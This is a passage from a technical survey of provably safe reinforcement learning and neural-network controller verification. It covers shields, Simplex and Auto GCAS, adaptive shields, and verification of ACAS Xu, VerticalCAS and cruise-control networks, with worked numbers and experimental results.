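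These few crashes show what happens at the edge of an envelope. In the example above, a follower that closes in from exactly 14 m is 9 m behind the leader after one second, closing at 6 m/s, and needs all 9 m to avoid a collision. If the gap suddenly shrinks to 7 m, the cars collide at about 2.8 m/s even if the follower brakes as hard as it can. Line 6 allows any action at this point, but none can prevent the collision.

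Fulton and Platzer then changed the reward for the times when the model monitor is false. They replaced the true-or-false monitor with a distance between the observed state and what the model can account for, and rewarded the agent for making that distance small. They aimed to bring the car back to states that the model describes.

| Probability of an error | Crashes with the original reward | Crashes with the reward for returning |
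|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

The paper concludes that the new reward begins to help as errors become more frequent, but the crash counts are too small to establish this. Counts of rare, independent events typically vary by about their square root, so the difference of 7 between 41 and 34 has a standard error of nearly 9. If the new reward made no difference, it would still come out ahead in all three rows about one time in eight. Fulton and Platzer's slides give 24 crashes instead of 34 in the last row. That would be stronger evidence, but neither document explains the discrepancy.

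Other results from the same experiments show how much the counts can vary. The constrained agent had 484 steady runs with errors and 473 without, although errors should not improve its driving. The ordinary agent had 153 steady runs after 1,000 steps with errors, but only 42 without. Repeated training with different random numbers would show which of these differences are not due to chance.

The test is also a poor one for the new reward because the errors, as the paper describes them, occur at random whatever the car does, so the agent cannot make them less frequent. An icy stretch of road that the car could leave would be a better test. The difference between a handful of crashes and 10,500, however, is far too large to be chance. Using even an inaccurate model prevented nearly all the crashes in this simulator.

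### Overriding at the last moment: Simplex and Auto GCAS

An older approach leaves the main controller unrestricted and overrides it only when it is about to cause harm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known form of this approach, the Simplex architecture. A primary controller, which may be a human, a neural network or complicated software, proposes an action. A monitor checks for danger, a simple backup controller always has a safe response ready, and a switch selects which of the two controllers operates the vehicle.

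In one version, the engineer first finds a set of states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe forever. The switch calculates the state that the proposed action would lead to, allows the action if that state is in the set, and otherwise switches to the backup. For the car at the stop line, the backup is braking and the loop invariant describes the set, so the switch rejects coasting in the same states as the verified model does.

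When the safe set is too complicated to write down, the switch can simulate the backup manoeuvre instead. It accepts the proposed action if the backup could still bring the vehicle from the next state to a state known to be safe, such as standing still.

Simplex and the controller monitor can reject exactly the same actions. Mitsch and Platzer present their ModelPlex monitors in a Simplex arrangement, with a fallback action for violations. ModelPlex adds a proof that connects the switching condition to the verified model. After a rejection, Justified Speculative Control instead lets the agent choose again from all the actions the model permits.

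The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the Simplex idea to fighter jets. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

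The designers ranked preventing collisions third among the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. For example, the system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a manoeuvre or switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical for acceptance. One pilot said that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single unnecessary pull-up.

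In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out how long the system could wait. From these flights they derived the rule that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground.

The F-16 version always performs the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. A single manoeuvre is easy to simulate in advance, and pilots trust it because it matches their own training.

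### Restricting choices or overriding them

An engineer can use either approach with a learning agent. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three techniques. Masking lets the agent choose only among actions proved safe, and the paper classes Fulton and Platzer's method as masking. Replacement swaps an unsafe action proposed by the agent for a safe one, chosen either at random or by a backup controller. Projection picks the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed.

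Masking has an advantage over a Simplex switch when several safe actions remain and the switch's backup is harsh. Suppose a cruise control agent proposes to accelerate when only braking at 3 m/s² or more is safe. A Simplex switch whose backup is full braking would brake at 10 m/s². A masked agent could brake at 3 m/s², and could learn that this is more comfortable.

Masking also keeps Q-learning's table consistent. Suppose all entries start at zero and the agent loses one point at every step until it follows steadily. The entries of the actions it tries become negative. A forbidden action is never carried out, so if the agent credits each result to the action that was carried out, the forbidden action's entry stays at zero, above those of the tried actions. The correction formula would then take this zero as the best future value. With a mask, the formula takes the maximum over permitted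 actions only.

When the safety system overrides an agent's actions, the agent needs a different remedy. It can credit the result to the action it proposed, so that a forbidden action gets the value of the action that replaced it. It can also receive a penalty for each override.

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three techniques on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor and found them all safe. Replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms, and adding a penalty for interventions improved the results further. These results are evidence against a general preference for masking, but the tests with continuous actions used a simple new form of it. This form represents the safe actions as a box with the same centre as the box of all actions, so it can exclude many safe actions.

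The choice between the techniques may matter less in the long run. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that overriding a learner's actions need not reduce its performance. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which changes an action exactly when that action would take the system out of the largest set of states that can be kept safe. It also requires that every trial start in this set, that rewards be bounded and that the environment and the filter stay the same over time.

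The filter lets every safe policy through unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available to the agent. The filtered behaviour is always that of some safe policy, so the agent can't do better than the best one. An algorithm that finds the best policy for the filtered system has therefore found the best safe policy. The guarantee doesn't cover how long learning takes. In experiments on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and the final performance matched or exceeded that of agents without a filter.

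The theorem requires the same filter during and after training. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a shield added only at deployment still ensures safety but may force the system to take poor actions. Oh and colleagues cite earlier reports of policies that keep proposing unsafe actions, so that control switches back and forth between the policy and the filter.

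For example, suppose the car approaching the stop line has a policy that was trained without the filter and always proposes coasting. The car starts 59 m from the line at 20 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and makes one decision per second. The filter makes it brake for one second, lets it coast for one second, then makes it brake for three more, and it stops 4 m before the line. A policy trained with the filter could learn to slow down earlier and more smoothly. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots with the filter they will have later so that they learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

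Restricting choices during learning is thus most attractive when there are few actions, checking them all takes little computation, and the backup would be much worse than the other safe options. Fulton and Platzer's car meets the first two conditions because it has three actions and a formula for each. If actions vary continuously, checking one proposed action is often much easier than describing the whole safe set, which favours overriding. With a finished controller or a human pilot, there is no learning process to restrict, so the engineer can only override.

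## Learning safely when the model is uncertain

Justified Speculative Control relies on a single verified model, so its safety guarantee no longer holds when the real world does not match that model. Bounds wide enough for every condition would prevent this, but the vehicle would then always have to drive as if conditions were at their worst. Later methods start with cautious assumptions and relax them as measurements arrive.

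### Several candidate models

In 2019 Fulton and Platzer, in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single model with a finite set of candidates. Each candidate has its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. In every control cycle, the algorithm, called μlearning, does the following:

1. It removes every candidate whose model monitor rejects the last movement.
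2. It keeps only the actions that the controller monitors of all remaining candidates accept.
3. It lets the learning algorithm choose among these actions.

Suppose the brakes of the car approaching the stop line deliver 4, 5 or 6 m/s², and nobody knows which. The car is 60 m from the line at 20 m/s and decides once per second whether to brake or coast. With the weakest brakes, it would need at least 70 m to coast for a second and still stop in time, so it has to brake. After one second of braking, its speed would be 16, 15 or 14 m/s, depending on the brakes. If the speed is 15 m/s, the brakes must deliver 5 m/s². The car is now 42.5 m from the line and may coast for the next second, because at this speed it needs only 37.5 m to do so safely. If 4 m/s² were still possible, it would need 43.1 m and would have to keep braking.

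The candidates come from verification-preserving model updates, Fulton and Platzer's term for programs that change a model and its proof together. One update adds a disturbance to the equations of motion, adjusts the controller's tests and extends the proof to match. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle and requires the vehicle to keep clear of the whole circle. A third derives linear equations of motion from recorded data, along with a controller and a proof. These updates take a lot of computation, so engineers would normally run them before the system goes into use.

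The safety theorem requires at least one of the initial candidates to be accurate. Every real movement agrees with an accurate candidate, so that candidate is never removed from the set, and the agent takes only actions that the candidate permits. The theorem also requires the remaining candidates to always have at least one permitted action in common. This can fail if, for example, one candidate permits only swerving left and another only swerving right.

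The algorithm cannot establish that the set contains an accurate candidate. If the brakes deliver only 3.5 m/s², the first second of braking rules out all three candidates. In the published listing, the agent may then take any action, because a condition on all remaining candidates is trivially true when none remain. The car could still have stopped in time by braking. A noisy speed sensor could have the same effect, since a reading of 15.1 m/s instead of 15 would also contradict every candidate.

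### Experiments that rule models out

The car can't learn about its brakes by coasting, because all three candidate models predict the same motion. An active version of μlearning uses the models' predictions to find actions that would distinguish between them, and with a set probability it requires the car to take one.

Fulton and Platzer prove that this eventually eliminates a wrong candidate, with probability tending to one, if every state offers an action that is safe under all candidates and distinguishes the wrong one from the accurate one. This condition is strong, and the car at the stop line does not meet it, because braking does not distinguish the candidates once the car has stopped.

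Without the condition, choosing experiments one at a time can fail. In a counterexample from the paper, a controller may set x to 0 or 1, but only once. Afterwards x either stays constant, grows at a rate of 5 or grows at a rate equal to x. If the controller sets x to 0 and x stays there, it rules out the rate of 5 but can never tell the other two candidates apart. Setting x to 1 would have distinguished all three.

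Fulton and Platzer tested μlearning on a cruise control in which an unknown factor multiplied the follower's acceleration relative to the leader. The factor changed between training episodes but stayed constant within each one. Over 1,000 episodes, μlearning had no crashes and earned substantially more reward than Justified Speculative Control, which had 204 crashes. The candidate models included this kind of error, so the test met the theorem's assumption by design.

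In a second test, a car crossed an intersection where it encountered another car, then approached a crosswalk where a pedestrian might stay on the pavement or step into the road. The algorithm restored the full set of candidates whenever the car started a new subtask. A pedestrian who has stayed on the pavement so far is consistent with both candidates, so the car has to allow for the pedestrian stepping out until the danger has passed.

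### Learning from images

All of this assumes that the monitors receive exact positions. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) gave their agent only images from a simulator. Before training the agent, they trained a neural network to locate the objects that matter for safety.

Hunt and colleagues trained the network using only one picture of each object and one background. They made the training images by pasting the objects onto the background at random positions and angles. For each four-by-four block of pixels, the network outputs the probability that the block contains the centre of an object, along with a correction for the centre's exact position inside the block. A block counts as a detection if its probability is at least 0.5 and no lower than those of the neighbouring blocks.

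The detected positions go to a controller monitor derived from a verified model. If the monitor rejects the agent's action, a guard replaces it with a safe action chosen at random. If the replacement were always the same, the agent could not distinguish proposing the unsafe action from proposing the safe one, so it would have no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action.

The agent receives the whole image, so it can pursue goals that the detector does not recognise. In one game, it has to collect X symbols and avoid O symbols, but the detector locates only the agent and the O symbols.

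Hunt and colleagues compared the guarded agent with an ordinary one, training both with proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm. The table gives the median of at least four training runs.

| Task | Reward, ordinary | Reward, guarded | Unsafe actions, ordinary | Unsafe actions, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| collect X, avoid O | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
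| reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| clean up among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The reward in the cleaning task is deliberately flawed. Hitting an obstacle removes it and scatters new rubbish, which the agent can collect for more reward. The guard prevents this unsafe behaviour whatever the reward is. However, both agents struggled to learn the last two tasks, so their rewards on those tasks are weak evidence of how much the guard would reduce a capable agent's reward.

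### When the detector is wrong

The proof assumes that every detected position is within ε of the true one. The theorem is about the detected positions, so the engineer has to build a margin for this error into the safety requirement. If the detector can misplace the car and an obstacle by up to 1 m each, they may be touching when the detected gap is 2 m. The verified model therefore has to keep the detected gap above 2 m to rule out a collision.

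Position errors larger than ε invalidate the proof. Missing an object altogether is worse than misplacing it, because no value of ε covers a missed object. If the detector gives an obstacle a probability of 0.49, the obstacle does not appear in the list of detections, so the monitor never checks it and the agent may drive into it. Hunt and colleagues also use no model monitor, so the system does not detect when the motion departs from the model.

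The zeros in the table therefore depend on a detector that worked well on simple images in which every object always has the same size. On a real road, the evidence for ε would have to come from testing the detector. Hunt and colleagues propose making the detectors robust against adversarial inputs, which are images designed to fool a network.

### One proof for a range of models

A finite set of candidates poorly represents a quantity that can take any value, such as brake strength. Feng and colleagues instead leave unknown quantities as symbols in a single safety proof. The shield, which checks the agent's actions and replaces unsafe ones, uses bounds on these quantities and tightens them while the system runs.

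In one of their examples, an agent commands a train to accelerate at u, anywhere between −B and A. The actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The factor θ could represent the condition of the engine and brakes, and φ a constant slope. The shield has a lower and an upper bound on θ, written θ_lo and θ_hi, and an upper bound φ_hi on φ. Full braking then delivers at least

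b = θ_lo·B − φ_hi

A command u that is not negative produces an acceleration of at most a = θ_hi·u + φ_hi. The train may carry it out if the distance left on its track is at least

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

This is the guard for an accelerating train with the exact values replaced by bounds. As new knowledge tightens the bounds, the guard can only become more permissive, so states that were safe remain safe.

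The condition as printed also uses θ_hi for braking commands, but the worst case for braking is θ_lo, because weak brakes respond least. The printed condition can therefore accept braking that is too gentle to keep the train safe. This illustrative example is not one of the four case studies that Feng and colleagues proved and tested.

The table shows how much track a train needs before the shield allows full acceleration. The train is travelling at 40 m/s with A = 0.5 m/s², B = 0.8 m/s² and a control cycle of 2 s, and its engine and brakes in fact respond exactly as commanded.

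| What the shield can assume | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| θ between 0.8 and 1.2, φ at most 0.08 m/s² | 1,609 m |
| bounds from 100 pairs of measurements | about 1,250 m |
| θ = 1 and φ = 0 exactly | 1,132 m |

The middle row comes from a sensor that measures the actual acceleration with random noise. If the train receives two different commands, subtracting one measured acceleration from the other cancels the unknown φ, and dividing the result by the difference between the commands gives an estimate of θ.

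With commands of −0.8 and 0.5 m/s² and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s², the estimate from one pair of measurements has a standard deviation of 0.054. To limit the chance of a wrong bound to one in 100 million, the shield needs a margin of 5.6 standard deviations, or 0.31 in each direction, which gives a wider range than the one it started with. Averaging 100 independent pairs reduces the margin to 0.03, but takes nearly seven minutes at one measurement per cycle.

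### A budget for statistical error

Every bound obtained from noisy measurements has some chance of being wrong. The engineer therefore sets a total safety budget, for example 10⁻⁷, and each new bound uses part of it. In the train example, the three bounds on θ and φ each have an error probability of 10⁻⁸, so together they use 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the budget.

The probability that at least one bound is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities, so it stays within the budget. If every bound is right, the logical proof applies. Feng and colleagues conclude that a system with a budget of ε stays safe for its whole run with probability at least 1 − ε. Once the budget is used up, the shield keeps using the last bounds.

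When an agent trains over many episodes, each with its own risk budget, the risks add up. A budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode limits the total risk over 4,000 episodes to 0.04%.

A separate inference policy decides when to combine measurements and how much of the budget to use. This policy can also be learned, but it is given only which measurements exist, not their values. Otherwise it could discard every measurement that makes the brakes look weak. Each measurement may be used in at most one control cycle, to prevent a more indirect form of this selection.

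The guarantee also depends on knowing how noisy the sensor is. If the standard deviation in the train example were 0.1 m/s² instead of 0.05, a margin of 5.6 standard deviations would shrink to 2.8, and the chance of a wrong bound would rise from one in 100 million to about one in 400. A sensor that always reads slightly high is also a problem, because averaging does not remove a constant error.

### What adapting gains

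Feng and colleagues compared an agent without a shield, one with an adaptive shield and one whose shield never updated its bounds. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive | Reward, fixed | Crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| train on varied tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
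| train on varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither kind of shielded agent crashed in any of these runs. The adaptive shield also recovered much of the reward lost with the fixed one. The unshielded aircraft still crashed 25 times on average in tests after training.

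The robot must cross a river without knowing where the bridge is, and it can detect the bridge only from nearby with its lamp on. It never crosses with a fixed shield, but with an adaptive one it learns to approach the river, turn on the lamp and follow the bank until it finds the bridge. Nobody programmed this search, whereas active μlearning chooses experiments by an explicit rule.

In the aircraft task, a simplified version of the ACAS X problem, the intruder may or may not be following the rules of collision avoidance. If it is, it never accelerates towards the ownship's side, so a gentler manoeuvre is enough. The ownship can receive two independent indications that the intruder is complying, each mistaken with a probability of 10⁻⁴. Relying on one indication would exceed the allowed error probability of 10⁻⁷, but the probability that both are mistaken is only 10⁻⁸. The shield therefore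 treats the intruder as hostile until the ownship has received both.

On the varied tracks, the slope is unknown and changes along the way, so a measurement becomes less useful as the train moves on. On the tracks with a precise sensor, the bound loosens by 0.2 m/s² for every 100 m. A policy that used new measurements at every step earned 9.6 there, compared with 8.5 for one that waited 20 steps. On the tracks with a noisy sensor, the slope changes much more slowly and averaging matters more, so waiting earned 8.7 and updating at every step earned only 6.4. The learned inference policy earned 9.1 in both settings, which was the best of the three with the noisy sensor and slightly worse than updating at every step with the precise one.

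The size of the budget matters. On the tracks with a noisy sensor, a budget of 10% per episode led to 124 crashes in training, more than the unshielded agent had. This is consistent with the theorem, because a 10% budget allows several hundred crashes over several thousand episodes. In the aircraft task, reducing the budget from 10% to 10⁻⁹ lowered the reward from 10.1 to 6.0, and no shielded aircraft crashed at any setting.

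The method requires more work from experts than a fully automatic tool would. The case studies produced 32 statements to prove. KeYmaera X proved 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour. The shield adds at most 15% to the training time.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Sometimes engineers cannot describe a system's behavior with equations, even if they leave a few constants unknown. They may know only its possible states and actions. An example is a robot on a slippery floor that sometimes ends up one square too far. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build shields for such systems when the number of states relevant to safety is finite.

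The method first samples every action in every state and calculates an interval for the probability of each outcome. It then builds a shield for the worst combination of probabilities within the intervals. The shield limits the probability of ever violating the safety requirement to a chosen value p and tracks how much of this allowance is left. If p is 5% and an action has a worst-case probability of 2% of immediate failure, about 3% remains for everything that follows.

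All the intervals contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, which is 95% in the experiments. If they do, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the risk at or below p. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the shield excludes no policy that would be safe in the worst case.

The intervals bound the model error, so the engineer does not need to specify a bound. But samples alone cannot prove that an outcome is impossible. Suppose a robot takes a step 1,000 times and never slips. If the model has 100 states and 4 actions, there may be 40,000 transitions, and each interval has to be very reliable for all the intervals to be right with 95% confidence. At that reliability, the probability of slipping could still be as high as 1.4%. The engineer has to supply either a list of all possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition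 that exists. If that minimum is 2%, the 1,000 steps are enough to rule out slipping with the same confidence.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shields on two versions each of a streaming task, a grid world and a game of Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. Their shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built. A shield built as if the estimated probabilities were exact often fell short of that level when there were few samples. On the slippery version of Pacman, small samples gave such wide intervals that no robust shield could meet the requirement. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and a policy that is safe 95% of the time completes 15 episodes without a violation nearly half the time.

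The samples came from a simulator. On a real machine, somebody would have to try every action, including the dangerous ones, in every relevant state before the shield existed. The adaptive shield for the train avoids this problem because it already protects the train while the measurements are being collected.

### When the system changes

The adaptive shield assumes that the unknown quantities stay the same during a run. Its bounds can only tighten, so if the train's brakes wear after the measurements, the shield keeps using a bound that is no longer true. Restarting the shield with a fresh budget before each journey would allow for wear between journeys, though not during one.

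*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) addresses changes that engineers know about by linking the shield to the vehicle's other engineering models. When someone changes the mass or the brakes in one of those models, a rule recalculates the shield.

The shield keeps the distance to every obstacle above the braking distance mv²/(2F), where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed and F its greatest braking force. A vehicle of 1,000 kg with a braking force of 5,000 N needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. With 500 kg of cargo it needs 60 m, and a shield that still assumed a mass of 1,000 kg would let it come 20 m too close.

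The learned controller cannot be recalculated in this way, because its behaviour comes from training. The method instead measures how well the controller performs under the new shield, for example how often it reaches its goal and how often the shield intervenes. If the results fall below set limits, the engineers fine-tune the controller, retrain it from scratch or redesign it. Poor results affect only performance, because the new shield already keeps the vehicle safe.

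This method must be given the change and a bounded set that contains every possible disturbance, so it cannot discover brake wear that is missing from the model. Stolz and colleagues tested it on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten circular obstacles, and they report that updating the shield maintained its safety guarantees when the vehicle changed. The simulation contained no disturbances, so it did not test the method's use of the disturbance set.

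## Proving that a neural network stays within the permitted actions

A shield checks a learned policy's actions while the vehicle is moving. After training, engineers can instead try to prove that the policy never chooses an action outside the control envelope. If they succeed, a shield would never need to override the policy.

The policies in this section are neural networks, which calculate their output in layers of simple units. In most of them, each unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which adds up weighted values from the previous layer and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so it is possible to prove theorems about it.

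### Small networks in place of a large table

ACAS Xu, the variant of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, advises turns. Its table of scores takes up more than 2 GB, which is a problem for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks that approximate the table in less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. Its outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to either side.

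*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier of the same name and applied it to these networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and each ReLU has two modes: it either passes on its sum or outputs zero. Once every unit's mode is known, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes. To avoid trying them all, Reluplex first ignores the relation between each unit's sum and its output, then corrects violations of it one at a time. It considers a unit's two modes separately only if it has to correct that unit repeatedly. Often, only about 10% of the units had to be split in this way.

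Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks tested ever outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The check took nearly eight hours. Another property took 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the check timed out on four more. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle invalidate a result. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) used Reluplex to prove 177 input regions free of either all wrong advisories or particular ones.

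### Why correct single answers do not prevent a collision

Each of these properties concerns one output for one input. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead, and a network advises a strong left turn, then a strong right turn a second later. Both outputs satisfy the property about approaching intruders, but if the network keeps alternating, the aircraft flies in an almost straight line into the intruder. A proof that rules this out has to include the aircraft's motion and the whole sequence of advisories.

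In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) analysed two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. They divided the possible states into cells and used a verifier to find every advisory the network might give in each cell. From these they calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated the step until no new cells appeared. If none of the reached cells contains a near mid-air collision, the system is safe for unlimited time.

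The first system, VerticalCAS, advises climbs and descents. It has been proved safe against an intruder in level flight, provided the pilot's acceleration stays within 5 ft/s² of the expected value. With a three-second pilot delay, the proof failed at first because the network could keep reversing its advice before the pilot had followed it. Adding a rule against second reversals solved this problem.

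Analysing the networks of HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, took 227 hours of processor time. The proof covers one pair of speeds, 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder, and assumes that the intruder flies straight. When the position readings could be wrong by 5%, the proof failed because many cells allowed both strong left and strong right turns. The method overestimates what can happen, so a failed proof does not show that a collision is possible.

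*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reported that there was still no proof that the ACAS Xu networks prevent every collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted one for the full range of speeds. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network, which leaves a finite number of inputs, so the network can be run on each one. Their program starts from every possible collision and works backwards one second at a time, keeping the earlier states in which the network's advisory would lead to the collision. If a path leads back to a distance beyond the system's range, the rounded system is unsafe.

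Within about a minute, the program found collisions that also happened without rounding. The model assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience and an intruder flying straight, so sensor errors, delayed responses and intruder maneuvers did not cause them. In one case, a faster intruder approaches from behind while the ownship is already moving out of its path, and the network turns the ownship back into that path. Such collisions are rare. Simulation found an average of 17 among 1.5 million random encounters at the same height, and about one in 21 million when the aircraft started at different heights.

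Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, and the proof took 32 minutes. But it does not cover the original networks, and it rules out collisions only at one-second intervals. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,000 ft/s cross the 1,000-ft collision zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks.

### From an envelope to a question about the network

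If a proof about the physics already identifies the safe actions in each state, the network's choices can be checked against them without following every encounter. Genin, Papusha and colleagues tried this in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, on a network with two layers of 16 units. They divided the states into 23.2 million cubes, of which only 185,000 were critical, meaning that the right action still avoids a collision and a wrong one may not. The network passed in only 21,400 of the critical cubes, and over 90% of the remaining critical cubes contained a counterexample. Fewer than 10% of randomly sampled scenarios entered a critical cube, so ordinary testing would rarely have examined these decisions.

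Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed a general method that starts from any envelope proved in dL:

1. The safety proof for the envelope supplies a loop invariant J.
2. ModelPlex derives the controller monitor M from the envelope.
3. A verifier searches for an input that satisfies J and for which the network's output violates M.
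4. If no such input exists, the network is safe for unlimited time.

The theorem behind the last step replaces the controller in the model with a program `net` that behaves exactly like the network. This program first assigns an arbitrary value to the action, then tests whether the network would output that value. If `init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe` has a proof and the verifier finds no counterexample, then

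`init → [(net; plant)*] safe`

also holds. The argument is the same induction over control cycles as for Justified Speculative Control. There the algorithm restricted the agent to actions that `ctrl` permits, whereas here the verifier has shown that the network never chooses any others while J holds.

Like the properties that Reluplex checked, the condition "J implies M" concerns a single decision. That is enough here because the invariant already covers everything that can follow a permitted action, so the verifier never has to calculate any motion.

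### The condition for a cruise control network

In Teuber and colleagues' cruise control, the leader drives at constant speed. The network receives the gap g and the rate w at which it grows, and outputs the relative acceleration a. This ranges from −A, when the follower accelerates hardest, to B, when it brakes hardest.

```
J  ≡  g > 0  ∧  w² ≤ 2Bg
M  ≡  a = B
   ∨  (a = 0  ∧  2B(g + wT) > w²)
   ∨  (−A ≤ a ≤ B  ∧  2B(g + wT + aT²/2) > (w + aT)²
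       ∧  (w + aT < 0  ∨  w > 0  ∨  w² < 2ag))
```

J means that full braking can still prevent a collision. M always permits full braking, and it allows the follower to keep its speed if J will still hold after a full cycle. It permits any other acceleration only if J holds at the end of the cycle and the gap does not reach zero before then.

The experiment used A = B = 100 and T = 0.1. Suppose the gap is 5 and the follower is closing at 25. J holds because 625 is less than 1,000. Keeping the speed would reduce the gap to 2.5, but the follower would then need more than 3.1 to stop, so M does not permit keeping the speed. Solving the inequality for a shows that the network must output more than about 21.6. The verifier has to prove such a bound for every combination of gap and speed in the range at once.

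### Conditions that ordinary verifiers do not accept

Fast network verifiers work with linear conditions. They accept one input region with flat sides and a list of forbidden output regions. M contains squares and products such as w·a, and combines its conditions with nested "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues' algorithm, Mosaic, translates formulas like M into queries that an ordinary verifier can handle.

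Mosaic first encloses each curved boundary between linear approximations. For example, a crude approximation bounds the stopping distance w²/(2B) by 12.5 for closing speeds up to 50 and by 50 for speeds up to 100, so a gap of more than 12.5 is enough at any speed up to 50. At a gap of 5 and a speed of 25, this approximation can't determine whether the gap is enough, although the exact formula gives a stopping distance of about 3.1. Mosaic keeps the exact formula for later.

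Next, it divides the inputs into non-overlapping regions and collects all the forbidden outputs for each region. The verifier then analyses each region once instead of repeating the work for every combination of conditions. This reduces about 2,400 combinations to 20 questions for the cruise control, and up to 39 trillion combinations to about 19,000 questions in the largest collision avoidance case.

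Some of the verifier's counterexamples exist only because of the approximation. To filter them out, Mosaic finds the region around each counterexample in which every ReLU stays in the same mode. The network is linear there, so a single linear formula can replace it, and an exact solver checks that formula against the original polynomial conditions. The solver needs only one variable per network input, which makes two for the cruise control. This last step makes the method complete, meaning that in principle it either proves the condition or finds a real violation.

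### A network that needed retraining

The larger of two cruise control networks trained for the experiment has four layers of 64 ReLUs. The researchers' tool, N³V, took 87 seconds to find the network unsafe and map all the regions where it makes wrong decisions. About 3% of inputs led to unsafe actions. In one simulated run, a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25 caused a crash.

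The researchers then trained the network further, starting about 13% of the runs in the regions that N³V had found. After two such rounds, unsafe decisions remained only at gaps of up to 0.08 and relative speeds between −2 and 0.1. N³V proved the network safe everywhere else in the tested range in about two minutes. The network still needs a small shield for the remaining region, and the researchers propose a backup controller that brakes fully.

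The tested range ends at a gap of 100. The theorem handles such limits through a test added to the model, which discards every run that leaves the range. The theorem therefore no longer covers a follower once its gap exceeds 100, even if it later closes in again.

Other tools did much worse on this problem. Four tools that analyse the network and the motion together were each given 0.009% of the states. NNV took nearly 12 minutes to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, and the other three proved nothing. Six general solvers for arithmetic formulas also failed to decide whether the networks satisfied the condition, some after 12 hours. The comparison with the first four tools is somewhat uneven, because N³V starts from an already proved envelope, while those tools have to compute the consequences of the motion.

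### Results for vertical collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues also checked a set of VerticalCAS networks, using the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for ACAS X advisories. The set has a separate network for each previous advisory, each with 270 ReLUs. The check covers intruders that fly level, within 8,000 ft of the ownship's height and 6 to 40 seconds away.

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Counterexample regions | First one found after |
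|---|---|---|---|---|
| do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none | – |
| do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none | – |
| descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 2 min |
| climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 5 min |
| strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 58 min |
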